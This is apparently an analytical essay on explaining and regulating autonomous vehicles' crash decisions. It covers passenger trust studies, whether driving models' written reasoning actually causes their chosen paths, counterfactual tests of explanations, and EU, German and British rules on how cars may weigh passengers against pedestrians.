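Participants' confidence in the driving fell by roughly 0.6 standard deviations when the explanation gave the wrong reason for the car's action, and by 0.9 when it also misdescribed the action. This surprised the researchers because the driving itself was identical. But the participants' reaction may have been reasonable, since a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian, and the next mistake of that kind could matter.

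Participants could catch the error because they could see the pedestrian, but someone hurt in a crash usually can't check a company's account of what the car's sensors detected. *What Did My Car Say?* also cites work by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. A plausible but false reason could therefore make a decision seem less arbitrary and raise trust in the car, at least until somebody exposed it.

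A vague explanation can protect a company in a similar way, because it gives passengers less to check. In a laboratory study with 39 participants, Omeiza varied how specific the explanations were and how accurately the car recognised its surroundings. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), which describes a matching experiment, reports that passengers felt safest in one of the conditions with specific explanations. It also suggests that the effect of recognition errors on passengers' anxiety may depend on how specific the explanations are. If so, a company could calm its passengers by giving vaguer explanations, as well as by reducing the errors.

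### Trust that the car deserves

An explanation that raises trust is useful only if the car deserves that trust. Suppose people rate their trust in a safe car and a dangerous one at 5 out of 10 each, because they can't tell them apart. If explanations raise both ratings to 7, passengers feel better but are no better at choosing between the cars. If explanations raise the safe car's rating to 7 and lower the dangerous car's to 3, average trust stays at 5, but passengers now have a reason to avoid the dangerous car. An experiment that tests only one standard of driving can't show which of these effects explanations have.

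Feeling in control also differs from having control. A passenger who hears "braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" may feel involved, but the car is already braking and the passenger cannot change what it does. In *What Did My Car Say?*, wrong explanations made more people want to take over, an option a robotaxi does not offer. Neither that study nor Omeiza's survey compared how much control people felt with how much they had.

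Explanations could give users some real control if they came while users could still choose another company or ask to get out. Omeiza's "why not" captions did not increase trust, but they helped people predict what the car would do next, so they might be useful for giving users this control.

Announcements during the ride may be least useful to the people who most want an explanation after a crash. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), most participants emphasised explanations for unusual situations, such as accidents, emergency braking and breakdowns. One wanted the car to explain itself because "being alone in a closed space can be a bit scary". This participant wanted reassurance as much as information, and a soothing message could provide reassurance without giving the real reason.

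### Drivers who improvise reasons

In some services, a person on board reassures passengers. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service that pools passengers in shared vehicles. Software decides whom to pick up, in what order and by which route. The vehicles are not AVs, and the interviews concerned detours and delays rather than crashes. But the drivers carry out decisions they did not make, and whose reasons they often cannot see, in front of passengers who want an explanation.

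Drivers had little training in how the system made decisions, so they worked out explanations from whatever clues they had. When a new pickup changed the route, one driver would say that another passenger had joined. Another driver told passengers that "this is set as the most efficient route overall". These explanations may well have been true. Drivers gave them because silence or an unconvincing answer could turn passengers against the driver, and passengers' ratings counted towards drivers' evaluations.

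A passenger who hears such an answer will probably find the detour less arbitrary, whether or not the driver has guessed correctly. But the answer doesn't change the software's decision or anyone's ability to check it. Sohn and colleagues warn that improvised explanations may differ from the system's logic, and that system logs don't record this work. The company may therefore never learn that its passengers found a decision baffling.

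Without a driver, passengers still have questions but no one in the vehicle to improvise answers. After a robotaxi crash, a remote agent could answer them with no more insight into the planner than a Shucle driver has into the routing software. A language model could also produce fluent reasons on request with no more insight than that. Because either might reduce complaints without giving the real reasons, a fall in complaints would be poor evidence that passengers had received them.

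### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which unexplained decisions seem arbitrary, researchers could keep the crash the same and vary only what people learn about the decision. Every participant would read that an AV braked in its lane and broke a pedestrian's leg, and that a swerve would have endangered its passenger. The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of five accounts:

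| Account | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Disclosed, impartial reason | The software weighs everyone's risk equally and expected less harm from braking |
| Disclosed, partial reason | The software counts its passenger's risk double |
| Withheld reason | The company knows why the car braked and refuses to say |
| Unavailable reason | The company has examined its records and nobody can say why the car braked |
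| Random choice | The two paths scored the same, and the software drew lots |

The experiment needs both disclosed reasons because using only the impartial one could not separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of hearing a reason people like.

Participants would rate how arbitrary the decision was. They would also judge, separately, whether the car had a relevant reason and whether the pedestrian had received a proper answer, since "arbitrary" can mean that either was missing. They would then rate fairness, blame and trust. About 300 people per account, or 1,500 in all, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two accounts, after allowing for the ten possible comparisons. That is less than half the number who took part in the experiments on justifications.

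If people rated the withheld reason as more arbitrary than the random choice, their main complaint would be secrecy, and publishing the rule would help even if the rule were to choose at random. If they rated the withheld and unavailable reasons alike, a company would gain little by truthfully saying it didn't know the reason. People might rate the passenger-first rule as less arbitrary than a withheld reason but more unfair. Companies would then have a motive to keep such a rule secret, and regulators a motive to make them publish it.

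Researchers could extend the design to cover trust and control. Some participants would read that the fleet has an excellent safety record and others that it has a poor one, to test whether an explanation makes people trust both fleets equally. In a simulator, some passengers could have a working stop button and others a dummy one, and both groups would rate how much control they felt.

Researchers could adapt Bodenschatz and colleagues' first study to involve real losses. A program would wipe out one participant's earnings, and that participant would then receive one of the five accounts. The researchers would have to make each account true, for instance by having the program draw lots in the random group. Losing a few euros is much less serious than breaking a leg, but the person rating the decision would have lost money because of it.

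## Whether the car's real reasons can be recovered

A company can give a pedestrian the real reason for a crash decision only if somebody can find it. A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, whereas a plausible one may name something that only could have produced it. How easily anyone can tell the two apart depends on the software. Some planners compare risks in steps that engineers can read. Others learn from recorded driving and turn camera images into a path with few readable steps, and several recent ones also write out a reason.

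### Planners with readable risk terms

An investigator who had the recorded inputs could use the software that Geisslinger and colleagues published to repeat the calculation, look at the rejected paths and rerun the planner with one weight changed.

Some of its rules translate easily into reasons a passenger would understand. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind them, and "passing was too risky" is the actual reason.

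Other rules would give an injured person something to contest. The planner gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger. It works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and treats a person as partly responsible for a collision outside their own area. A family could learn that the software had discounted a pedestrian's risk because the pedestrian crossed illegally. The family might reply that the pedestrian was running from an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software has too little information to judge such things, and they left the size of the discount to future research.

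Tolksdorf and colleagues recorded both the risk to the AV and the risk to everyone else in all their simulations, even when the planner was minimising only one of them. With a record like that, an investigator could see how much risk to other people a car had calculated while minimising only the risk to itself.

In their merging scenes, an investigator could read from the calculation why the AV merged where it did. The planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when it assumed that other drivers were fairly sure where the AV was heading, but slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle when it assumed they were less sure. However, the researchers had set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. An explanation of the merge would therefore describe the calculation accurately but depend on an assumed number.

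Both planners also rely on a neural network to predict where people will go. Tolksdorf and colleagues noticed that their network often predicted physically impossible movements, and replaced those predictions with a simple rule that assumes a steady speed and rate of turn. An investigator can tell how such a planner used a prediction, but not why the network made it.

### Why the car swerved instead of braking

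A contrastive explanation, like Omeiza's "why not" captions, gives only the reasons why one thing happened instead of another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

For the brake-or-swerve example with equal weights, the explanation would be that the car swerved instead of braking in its lane because it calculated an expected total harm of 0.07 from swerving and 0.08 from braking. If harm to the passenger had counted double, the car would have stayed in its lane, because swerving would then have scored 0.13.

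That is already more informative than "to avoid a pedestrian". But several other changes would also have kept the car in its lane:

| Number in the calculation | Value the car used | Value at which it would have braked |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's weight compared with the pedestrian's | 1 | Above 1.17 |
| Chance of hitting the pedestrian when braking | 40% | Below 35% |
| Chance of hitting the lorry when swerving | 10% | Above 11.7% |
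| Severity of hitting the lorry | 0.6 | Above 0.7 |

Each row gives a true explanation, but the top row makes the swerve look like company policy, while the others make it look like the result of an estimate. A company that didn't want to discuss its weights could truthfully say that the car would have braked if it had estimated a slightly lower chance of hitting the pedestrian. A fair explanation would mention the weights and any estimate that would have changed the result if it had been slightly different.

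None of these explanations shows where the numbers came from. The 40 per cent might come from a prediction network, and the 0.6 from a statistical model of past crashes. The equal weights might be a default that nobody discussed. A manufacturer that copied the code from Geisslinger and colleagues could end up with the equal weights they used in their tests without choosing them.

Contrastive explanations are short because they leave out whatever the two options have in common. In Winikoff's example, six reasons explain why a software agent getting coffee fetches its own staff card, but only two of them explain why it didn't borrow a colleague's. The method also assumes that the agent's earlier actions need no explanation. That assumption is reasonable in the coffee example, but it is risky for a crash because braking and swerving start from the same approach speed. An explanation of why the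 car swerved instead of braking would therefore leave out the possibility that it had been going too fast to stop. Investigators would have to ask about the speed separately.

### Explanations added to learned models

A learned driving model may not contain a number for the weight given to the passenger's safety. Engineers train a neural network on recorded driving until it produces paths like those of good drivers. What the network learns is spread across millions or billions of parameters, few of which can be interpreted on their own.

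Engineers can try to explain such a model afterwards. *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guide for the car industry, describes methods that work backwards through a network to find which parts of the camera image affected its output most. The results are often displayed as a heatmap. A bright patch over a pedestrian suggests that the pedestrian affected the output, but it doesn't show whether the model protected the passenger at the pedestrian's expense. Engineers can also train a separate system to describe driving in sentences, using explanations that people have written for recorded scenes.

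A sentence of this kind can be plausible and wrong. Suppose that in the training recordings, a car ahead is nearly always braking when a pedestrian is at a crossing. The driving model might learn to respond to the brake lights, while the describing system writes "slowing for a pedestrian". Anyone watching would agree with the sentence. They would discover the mistake only when a pedestrian stepped out with no car ahead and the model failed to slow down.

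Asking passengers whether they find an explanation clear or reassuring would not expose this error. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires something like altering the input and watching what changes. According to Omeiza and Kunze, researchers on automated driving have mostly relied on user studies instead.

### Models that write their reasons first

Engineers built models that produce readable reasoning because earlier learned models lacked transparency, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and produces both text and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents such a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model writes a "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, and its training rewarded agreement between the text and the path.

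Writing the reason before the path does not make the path depend on the reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the part of Alpamayo that draws the path has access to the camera images, the car's recent motion and the instructions, as well as the written reason. That part could learn to brake from the images alone, and a written sentence about a pedestrian would then have no effect on the path.

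*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave early evidence that a driving model's written reasoning may not cause its plan. The researchers trained models with and without various kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. They suggested that the reasoning is instead a by-product of training.

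But a model trained without reasoning may learn another way to drive, so this result doesn't show what the text does in a model that has it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the text's effect directly by editing it inside four finished models. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless characters, or rewrote it to give a different decision, such as "nudge left" instead of "nudge right". They measured how much further the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

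| Model | Path shift, text deleted | Path shift, decision rewritten | Path shift, cameras blanked | Path went the way the text said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | No clear effect | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

The shifts are averages over the whole path. ORION drove a different set of scenes from the other three. The last column counts scenes in which the unedited text described an upcoming move to the left or right.

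AutoVLA's path matched its text about nine times in ten, as the last column shows, but rewriting the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. The most likely explanation is that the text and path usually agree because both come from the same images, and that the text does little to steer the car. Alpamayo-1.5's path responds to the meaning of its text, but matched what the text said in fewer than half of the scenes.

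That second result may understate the influence of the written reason. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that moves left to get round a parked lorry may be back in the middle of its lane by then. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about two metres on average, which is enough to decide whether a car hits somebody. The written reason has some influence in this model, but far less than the cameras do.

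Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object that the text had named as the cause, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran three of the models again. The new text never mentioned the erased object, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a stopped truck as the reason for moving right. With the truck erased, the text gave an entering vehicle as the reason for moving left, but the path was almost the same. An investigator who had read only the original text would have attributed the path to the truck.

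In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change at all. This result is more extreme, but it comes from a single scene, so the average from Manalu and colleagues, who used 349 driving events, is the better guide.

In the main test, 13 models answered 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light might cause the car to move, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car would not matter. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the human driver's path. With only 13 models, the test could have missed a moderate link, but it gives no reason to treat a model's good answer about causes as evidence of what produced its predicted path.

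### Making the path depend on the reason

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Using 200 samples, they compared one version of the driving model Alpamayo with another that had received further training by trial and reward. The extra training often brought the model's path closer to the human driver's, even when its written reasoning did not improve or got worse.

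They also showed that agreement between text and path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The two would always agree if the text determined the path, but they could also agree if the model chose the path in some other way and the text was only a rationalisation. A company that monitored its cars for mismatches, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes, could therefore find good evidence against a stated reason but would learn little from a match.

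The training examples are part of the problem. One way to produce them is to show a language model a recorded scene and what the driver did next, and have it write the reason. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) raises the concern that this merely makes a known outcome easier to justify. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead takes its examples from a rule-based planner and turns the planner's record of constraints, safety checks and scores into the written reason. Those reasons are faithful to the planner, but a network trained to imitate both the reasons and the paths could still learn to produce them separately. It would therefore need the kind of test that Manalu and colleagues ran on theirs.

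Foutter and colleagues trained a model to check whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the path, and used its scores as a reward to train the driving model. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over one standard training method and by 18 per cent over another, while the driving remained competitive. But the measure still tests consistency, which they themselves argue cannot show how the model reached its decision. They found more persuasive evidence when they altered scenes to create rare situations, and the driving model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing one.

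A stricter approach states the reasons outside the learned model and applies them through a fixed rule. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left a finished planner unchanged and had a separate model list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A fixed rule then removed or shortened any path that conflicted with those facts. Whenever the rule changed the path, an investigator could name the fact responsible.

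The fact might be wrong, and an early version of the sheet missed about a third of the red lights in real scenes. But if a wrong fact can be shown to have changed the path, engineers know what to repair. When Jain and colleagues fed the same facts into learned components instead, they could detect no benefit. Their rule, however, explains only the changes it makes. When a path breaks none of the stated facts, we still can't tell why the original planner preferred it.

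### Tracing a decision to earlier mistakes

An investigator could look for the experiences that taught the model to act as it did, instead of looking for the reason inside the model. Irfan, Khatim and Arief did this in *D'BEAST* (2026) with a small driving program that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The program represented each situation by seven features, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest object, and kept a table with a value for each of nine actions in each situation. It always chose the action with the highest value.

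A log recorded every change to the table during training, so Irfan and colleagues could rebuild the table exactly as if chosen events had never happened. They focused on bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or driving too fast near a pedestrian. On the hardest route, the full program reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they removed the bad experiences from the last stage of training, the program never reached its goal.

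They then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the reduced programs failed, and asked why the full program would have acted differently. In 46 cases, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the full program choose the failing action. In 25 cases, changing a single experience in this way was enough.

One question was why the program would brake and steer left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same situation had taken the car off the road, which cut the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. With that event removed from the log, the program accelerated straight ahead. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so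 the bad ones were not always the whole reason.

This partly explains where a number came from, which the contrastive explanation of the swerve could not do. It also leads back to people's choices, such as the penalties they set for training. This program lost 1 point for driving too fast near a pedestrian without hitting them, the same as for touching the edge of the lane, and 100 points for leaving the road. A developer who traced a crash to one of these events would still have to justify the penalty.

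The method is far from working on a real AV. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, and many of the program's choices were so close that a tiny change could flip them. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the program settled arbitrarily, by the order in which it listed the actions. Editing the log also doesn't show what would have happened in a new round of training, because the program would have tried different actions. Most importantly, exact replay works only for a table. For a neural network, researchers would have to estimate each experience's influence and then check the estimates.

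### Whether explainable cars drive worse

Engineers often assume that the best-driving software is the hardest to explain, and results from Jain and colleagues partly support this. They scored driving on a benchmark that combines safety checks with progress and comfort. Two learned components that take no stated facts as input raised the score on hard scenes from 41.2 to 51.8, by far the largest improvement in the study. Adding a limit based on the stated free distance left that score almost unchanged, at 52.2, and lowered the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2.

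But the loss in performance may come more from errors in the facts than from making them readable. On the original planner, the full set of fact checks gained 2.4 points on hard scenes, although Jain and colleagues could not rule out that changing the same paths without consulting the facts would have done as well. When they supplied exact facts from maps and labels, the checks beat the equivalent control by 3.6 points, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Better perception might therefore reduce how much this kind of explanation lowers performance.

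*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes long written reasoning as too slow for driving in real time. Reconstructing a decision after a crash avoids that delay.

None of these studies compares a readable planner with a learned one on crash decisions. The evidence suggests that carmakers would lose a good deal by giving up learned models for perceiving a scene and choosing among ordinary paths. It doesn't show that they would lose anything by adding a short, readable rule for dividing danger between a passenger and a pedestrian. With such a rule, they could explain how the car divides the risk, though not every estimate behind the decision.

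### A test for explanations of a crash

These studies suggest a test that investigators could apply to any proposed explanation of a crash decision:

1. Run the recorded inputs through the version of the software that was in the car, and check that it produces the path the car took. Alpamayo builds its path from random noise, so for a model like that the record has to include the random numbers as well.
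2. Change the stated cause and nothing else. The path should change to the one that, according to the explanation, the car would otherwise have taken.
3. Make a comparable change to something that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The path should stay much the same.

Testing one cause at a time can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the car in the brake-or-swerve example gives its passenger double weight and also puts the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 34 per cent when it should be 40. It brakes and hits the pedestrian. If investigators correct only the weight, braking scores 0.068 and swerving 0.07, so the car still brakes. If they correct only the estimate, braking scores 0.08 and swerving 0.13, so it still brakes. Neither fault seems to matter when tested alone, but with both corrected the car swerves. Investigators therefore have to test combinations, as Irfan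 and colleagues did when they searched for the smallest group of experiences that changed a decision.

An explanation from a planner with readable risk terms is fairly easy to test in this way. For a learned model, investigators can test an explanation that names an object by erasing the object from the recording, if the edit leaves no traces. An explanation that the model favoured its passenger is harder to test, because the model may have no explicit weight for the passenger that investigators could change. They could instead run the model through many versions of the scene, gradually raising the pedestrian's danger until the path changes. If the model swerved only when this would spare the pedestrian at least twice the harm it would cause the passenger, it would be acting as if harm to the passenger counted double. That would describe the model's behaviour in similar scenes, but it might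 not hold on a different road.

For some crash decisions, no explanation will pass testing. The company should then say that it doesn't know why the car acted as it did, even if the model has produced a sensible explanation.

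## What the law fixes in advance and whom it holds responsible

The law can limit in advance what a car's software may do and decide after a crash who pays, even if nobody can find out why the car hit a pedestrian. The European Union and Germany forbid software that ranks passengers' lives above other people's or chooses between people by personal characteristics such as age. They leave most other crash decisions to the manufacturer. British and American law deals more with who is responsible for the car than with whom the car should protect.

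### Two bans in EU law

A manufacturer has to satisfy *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) to sell a fully automated vehicle with EU approval. The regulation applies to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a predefined route, including robotaxis, and to cars that park themselves. It does not apply to Level 3 cars, which have their own UN regulation.

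In an emergency, the car must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and to minimise the danger to people inside and outside it. Two further provisions apply when lives are at stake:

- If some risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by their personal characteristics.
- The protection of people outside the vehicle may not be "subordinated" to the protection of people inside it.

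*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect on 24 March 2026 and produced the current version of the regulation. It left both bans unchanged and added rules for automated valet parking. A car that is parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone who is in its path or moves into it. Legislators don't have to say whom the car should hit because at that speed they can require it to hit nobody, which they can't require of a robotaxi doing 50 km/h on a city street.

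### The ethical knob under the EU rules

The ethical knob that Contissa and colleagues proposed has three modes, and the EU rules treat them differently:

| Mode | How it treats the passenger | Under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | The passenger's life comes first | Breaks the second ban |
| Impartial | All lives count the same | Complies |
| Altruistic | Other people's lives outweigh the passenger's | Breaks neither ban, but may break the duty to minimise danger to everyone |

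The second ban protects people outside the car from being ranked below the passenger, but no matching provision protects the passenger. An extremely altruistic setting would still be hard to defend. If the passenger's weight were 0.1, the car would accept a 90 per cent risk of killing its passenger to spare a pedestrian an 11 per cent risk of death, which does not minimise overall danger.

If the knob is continuous, any weight above 0.5 appears to be illegal, because the car would then give a pedestrian's life less weight than the passenger's. The regulation contains no tolerance, and even at 0.51 the car would sometimes endanger a pedestrian more than it would have endangered its passenger, so a manufacturer probably could not defend that setting as a slight preference rather than subordination.

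These provisions do not mention settings chosen by users. A manufacturer could therefore ask for approval of a knob that runs from 0.5 down to some lower limit, so that users could accept extra risk but not shift it onto others. This resembles the hybrid Formosa proposed, a legal default that users may adjust within limits. The approval authority would have to accept every position on the knob, including its effect on passengers who had not chosen the extra risk, such as a child in the back seat.

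The regulation guarantees passengers more limited control. They must have a way to ask the car to stop safely and, if the service uses remote staff, a way to call those staff.

### Germany's statute and the "Mercedes rule"

Germany legislated a year before the EU, with its 2021 Autonomous Driving Act. The Act's main provision, as translated in Kirchmair's (2023) *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life before other interests, such as property. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

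The ban on weighting people by physical constitution is difficult to apply. Leben's rule protects whoever is least likely to survive, and a frail pedestrian of 80 is less likely to survive than a healthy one of 20. A car that spared the older pedestrian for this reason would be weighting people by their constitution. Yet under the EU regulation, a car's strategy should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. The two requirements are compatible if vulnerability means being on foot rather than in a car, but the regulation does not define it. It is also unclear whether a car may consider the motorcyclist's helmet in Goodall's example.

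Fault is probably different, because what somebody has just done is not a personal characteristic in the sense of these examples. The discount that Geisslinger and colleagues apply to people who caused the danger may therefore well be legal.

A 2022 decree prohibited self-driving cars from putting their passengers first, which the German statute alone had not done. According to Kirchmair, this provision, known as the "Mercedes rule", was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's self-driving cars would give priority to the people inside. The decree, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, an online reference on German traffic law, applies when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of others. In that case, the car must not rank the others' protection below the occupants'.

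The decree also requires the car to avoid a collision whenever it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody. This is close to the engineers' rule of braking in lane. In the brake-or-swerve example, swerving would have endangered the passenger, so the decree neither requires nor forbids it. A car that always braked would probably comply, even though braking is worse for the pedestrian in this case, because it would not rank anybody. A car that braked because its software gave the passenger double weight would break the Mercedes rule if the pedestrian's life was in danger. The same manoeuvre can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how the software weights the people involved, which no witness can see.

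### Whether numbers count

Germany's Ethics Commission also wanted to forbid offsetting victims against one another. Kirchmair points out that the legislature neither adopted this as a general ban nor required cars to save as many people as possible. The German bans and the two EU bans all leave the matter open. If a car must hit either five people or one, a manufacturer can apparently choose to save the five, to stay on course or perhaps to draw lots.

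Most German lawyers would object to saving five people by steering into one, because they read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on weighing lives against each other. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger takes the same view of Austrian law. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, holds an intermediate position. He thinks that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that there is still a duty to minimize deaths.

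Kirchmair thinks the law should go further than this. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take measures to protect life, and Kirchmair argues that this obligation gives the principle of minimising harm a prominent role, possibly even when that means sacrificing one person to save several. Kirchmair also doubts the German position partly because most people in surveys want cars to save the larger number, but does not think surveys alone can decide the question.

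Kirchmair argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make life-and-death decisions, except in emergencies such as those in which their own lives are at stake. But when the law leaves open how a vehicle should be programmed for a crash, somebody at the company makes that decision anyway. Contissa and colleagues tried to extend the emergency exception to a passenger who picks a setting at home, but Kirchmair is clear that individuals should not choose the programming.

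Current European law therefore imposes only part of a mandatory ethics setting. It removes the self-protective option that creates Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, but it does not replace that option with their rule of minimising harm or any other complete rule. As a result, two manufacturers could both get approval for cars that would act differently in the same crash.

### Danger short of an unavoidable choice

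Both bans concern threats to human life. Read literally, they do not cover a car that would break a pedestrian's leg to spare its passenger a bruise. They are also part of the rules for emergencies, but most of the risk that cars shift from one person to another arises in ordinary driving.

For ordinary driving, the EU regulation requires safe speeds and "appropriate distances" from other road users. It gives the highest priority to protecting human life, but this does not settle whom to favor when two people's lives are both slightly at risk. When an AV overtakes a cyclist, for example, the manufacturer still decides how much risk to impose on the passenger to give the cyclist more room.

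Braking raises the same problem in vehicles with standing passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the EU regulation limits these vehicles to an acceleration or deceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, so that people don't fall over. Under the regulation, exceeding the limit may be appropriate, for instance in an emergency. At 50 km/h, a shuttle bus that keeps to the limit needs about 40 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, only hard braking will stop the shuttle in time, but it may throw a dozen passengers to the floor. The regulation does not specify how likely a collision must be before the passengers should have to take that risk.

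Legislators can be more exact. Under the German decree, an AV that crosses the path of somebody with right of way must leave a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds. For a car approaching at 50 km/h, that means a gap of about 42 metres. A manufacturer that departs from this figure must justify and document its reasons. The rule makes the AV's passengers wait a little longer on every trip to make other people safer.

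The general safety test also leaves open how risk is divided between passengers and pedestrians. An AV fails the test if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a comparable vehicle driven by a person. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of driving as a possible target. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that this figure counts everyone killed in the accidents, and that manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Manufacturers must also show that risk does not rise overall in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. Two fleets with the same total could both pass, however differently they divided it.

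### How an authority would find a hidden bias

An approval authority can check for a forbidden weight before the car goes on sale. The manufacturer has to analyse how its system makes decisions, including those about emergency manoeuvres, and keep the analysis open for inspection. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical", and runs or orders its own tests.

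In a planner with readable risk terms, an inspector could look up the weight given to the passenger's risk. With a learned model, the inspector would have to infer any bias from the car's behaviour, and would then need to know how much bias amounts to subordination. The European Commission's research centre has published guidance for these authorities, but the guidance doesn't set that threshold. Neither the 2024 interpretation nor its second addendum (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*) includes guidance on the emergency provisions, which contain both bans.

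### Who pays in Germany

The EU regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the vehicle meets the requirements, but national law determines who compensates victims. In Germany, the vehicle's holder pays first. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, restated that the holder is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the power to decide on its use, whether or not they own it. The holder of a private car is usually its owner, while the holder of a robotaxi will normally be the company that runs the service, not the passenger.

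Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the car's holder must pay even if they did nothing wrong, unless the cause was force majeure. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally €5 million, but it is €10 million if the car was driving itself. A driver who was not at fault is not liable.

Under this arrangement, compensation largely does not depend on explaining the car's decision. A pedestrian's family does not have to show that the car favoured its passenger, or even that its software was defective. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), concludes that holder liability leaves no gap in the protection of victims. It says the unsettled question is how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost.

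Holder liability does little to discourage a selfish setting, because the holder pays in any case. Other federal laws might discourage it more. The Act leaves wider liability under those laws intact, so a holder who knowingly chose to endanger pedestrians could also face a claim based on fault.

Germany also puts a named person, the "technical supervisor", in charge of each car's operation. The supervisor can deactivate the car at any time and may delegate tasks to trained assistants. Supervisors need an engineering qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. This partly meets Kozlovski's demand that whoever answers for an AV should have the training and the means to do so. But the supervisor is no better able than a passenger to intervene in the last second before a crash, and did not choose the weights used in the car's crash decisions.

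### Britain's protected user

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no ban like the European ones. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer roads overall. The government began gathering evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Unless the principles address how cars distribute risk, a British manufacturer could meet the standard with a car that slightly favours its passengers, as a careful and competent human driver might.

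The Act is much more specific about who is responsible. Some AVs will need a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take the controls. While the car is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving properly once the car has handed back control. An authorised company, often the manufacturer, must ensure that the car still meets the legal test for self-driving, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Cars without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator.

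An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer may limit its cover if the insured person altered the software without permission, which could affect anyone who installed their own egoistic setting.

### The United Nations, the United States and China

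Common international rules may eventually replace some of these national ones. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, submitted a draft regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it that month as Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. Countries that apply a UN regulation of this kind accept each other's approvals, so any crash behaviour it permits could become normal in many countries at once.

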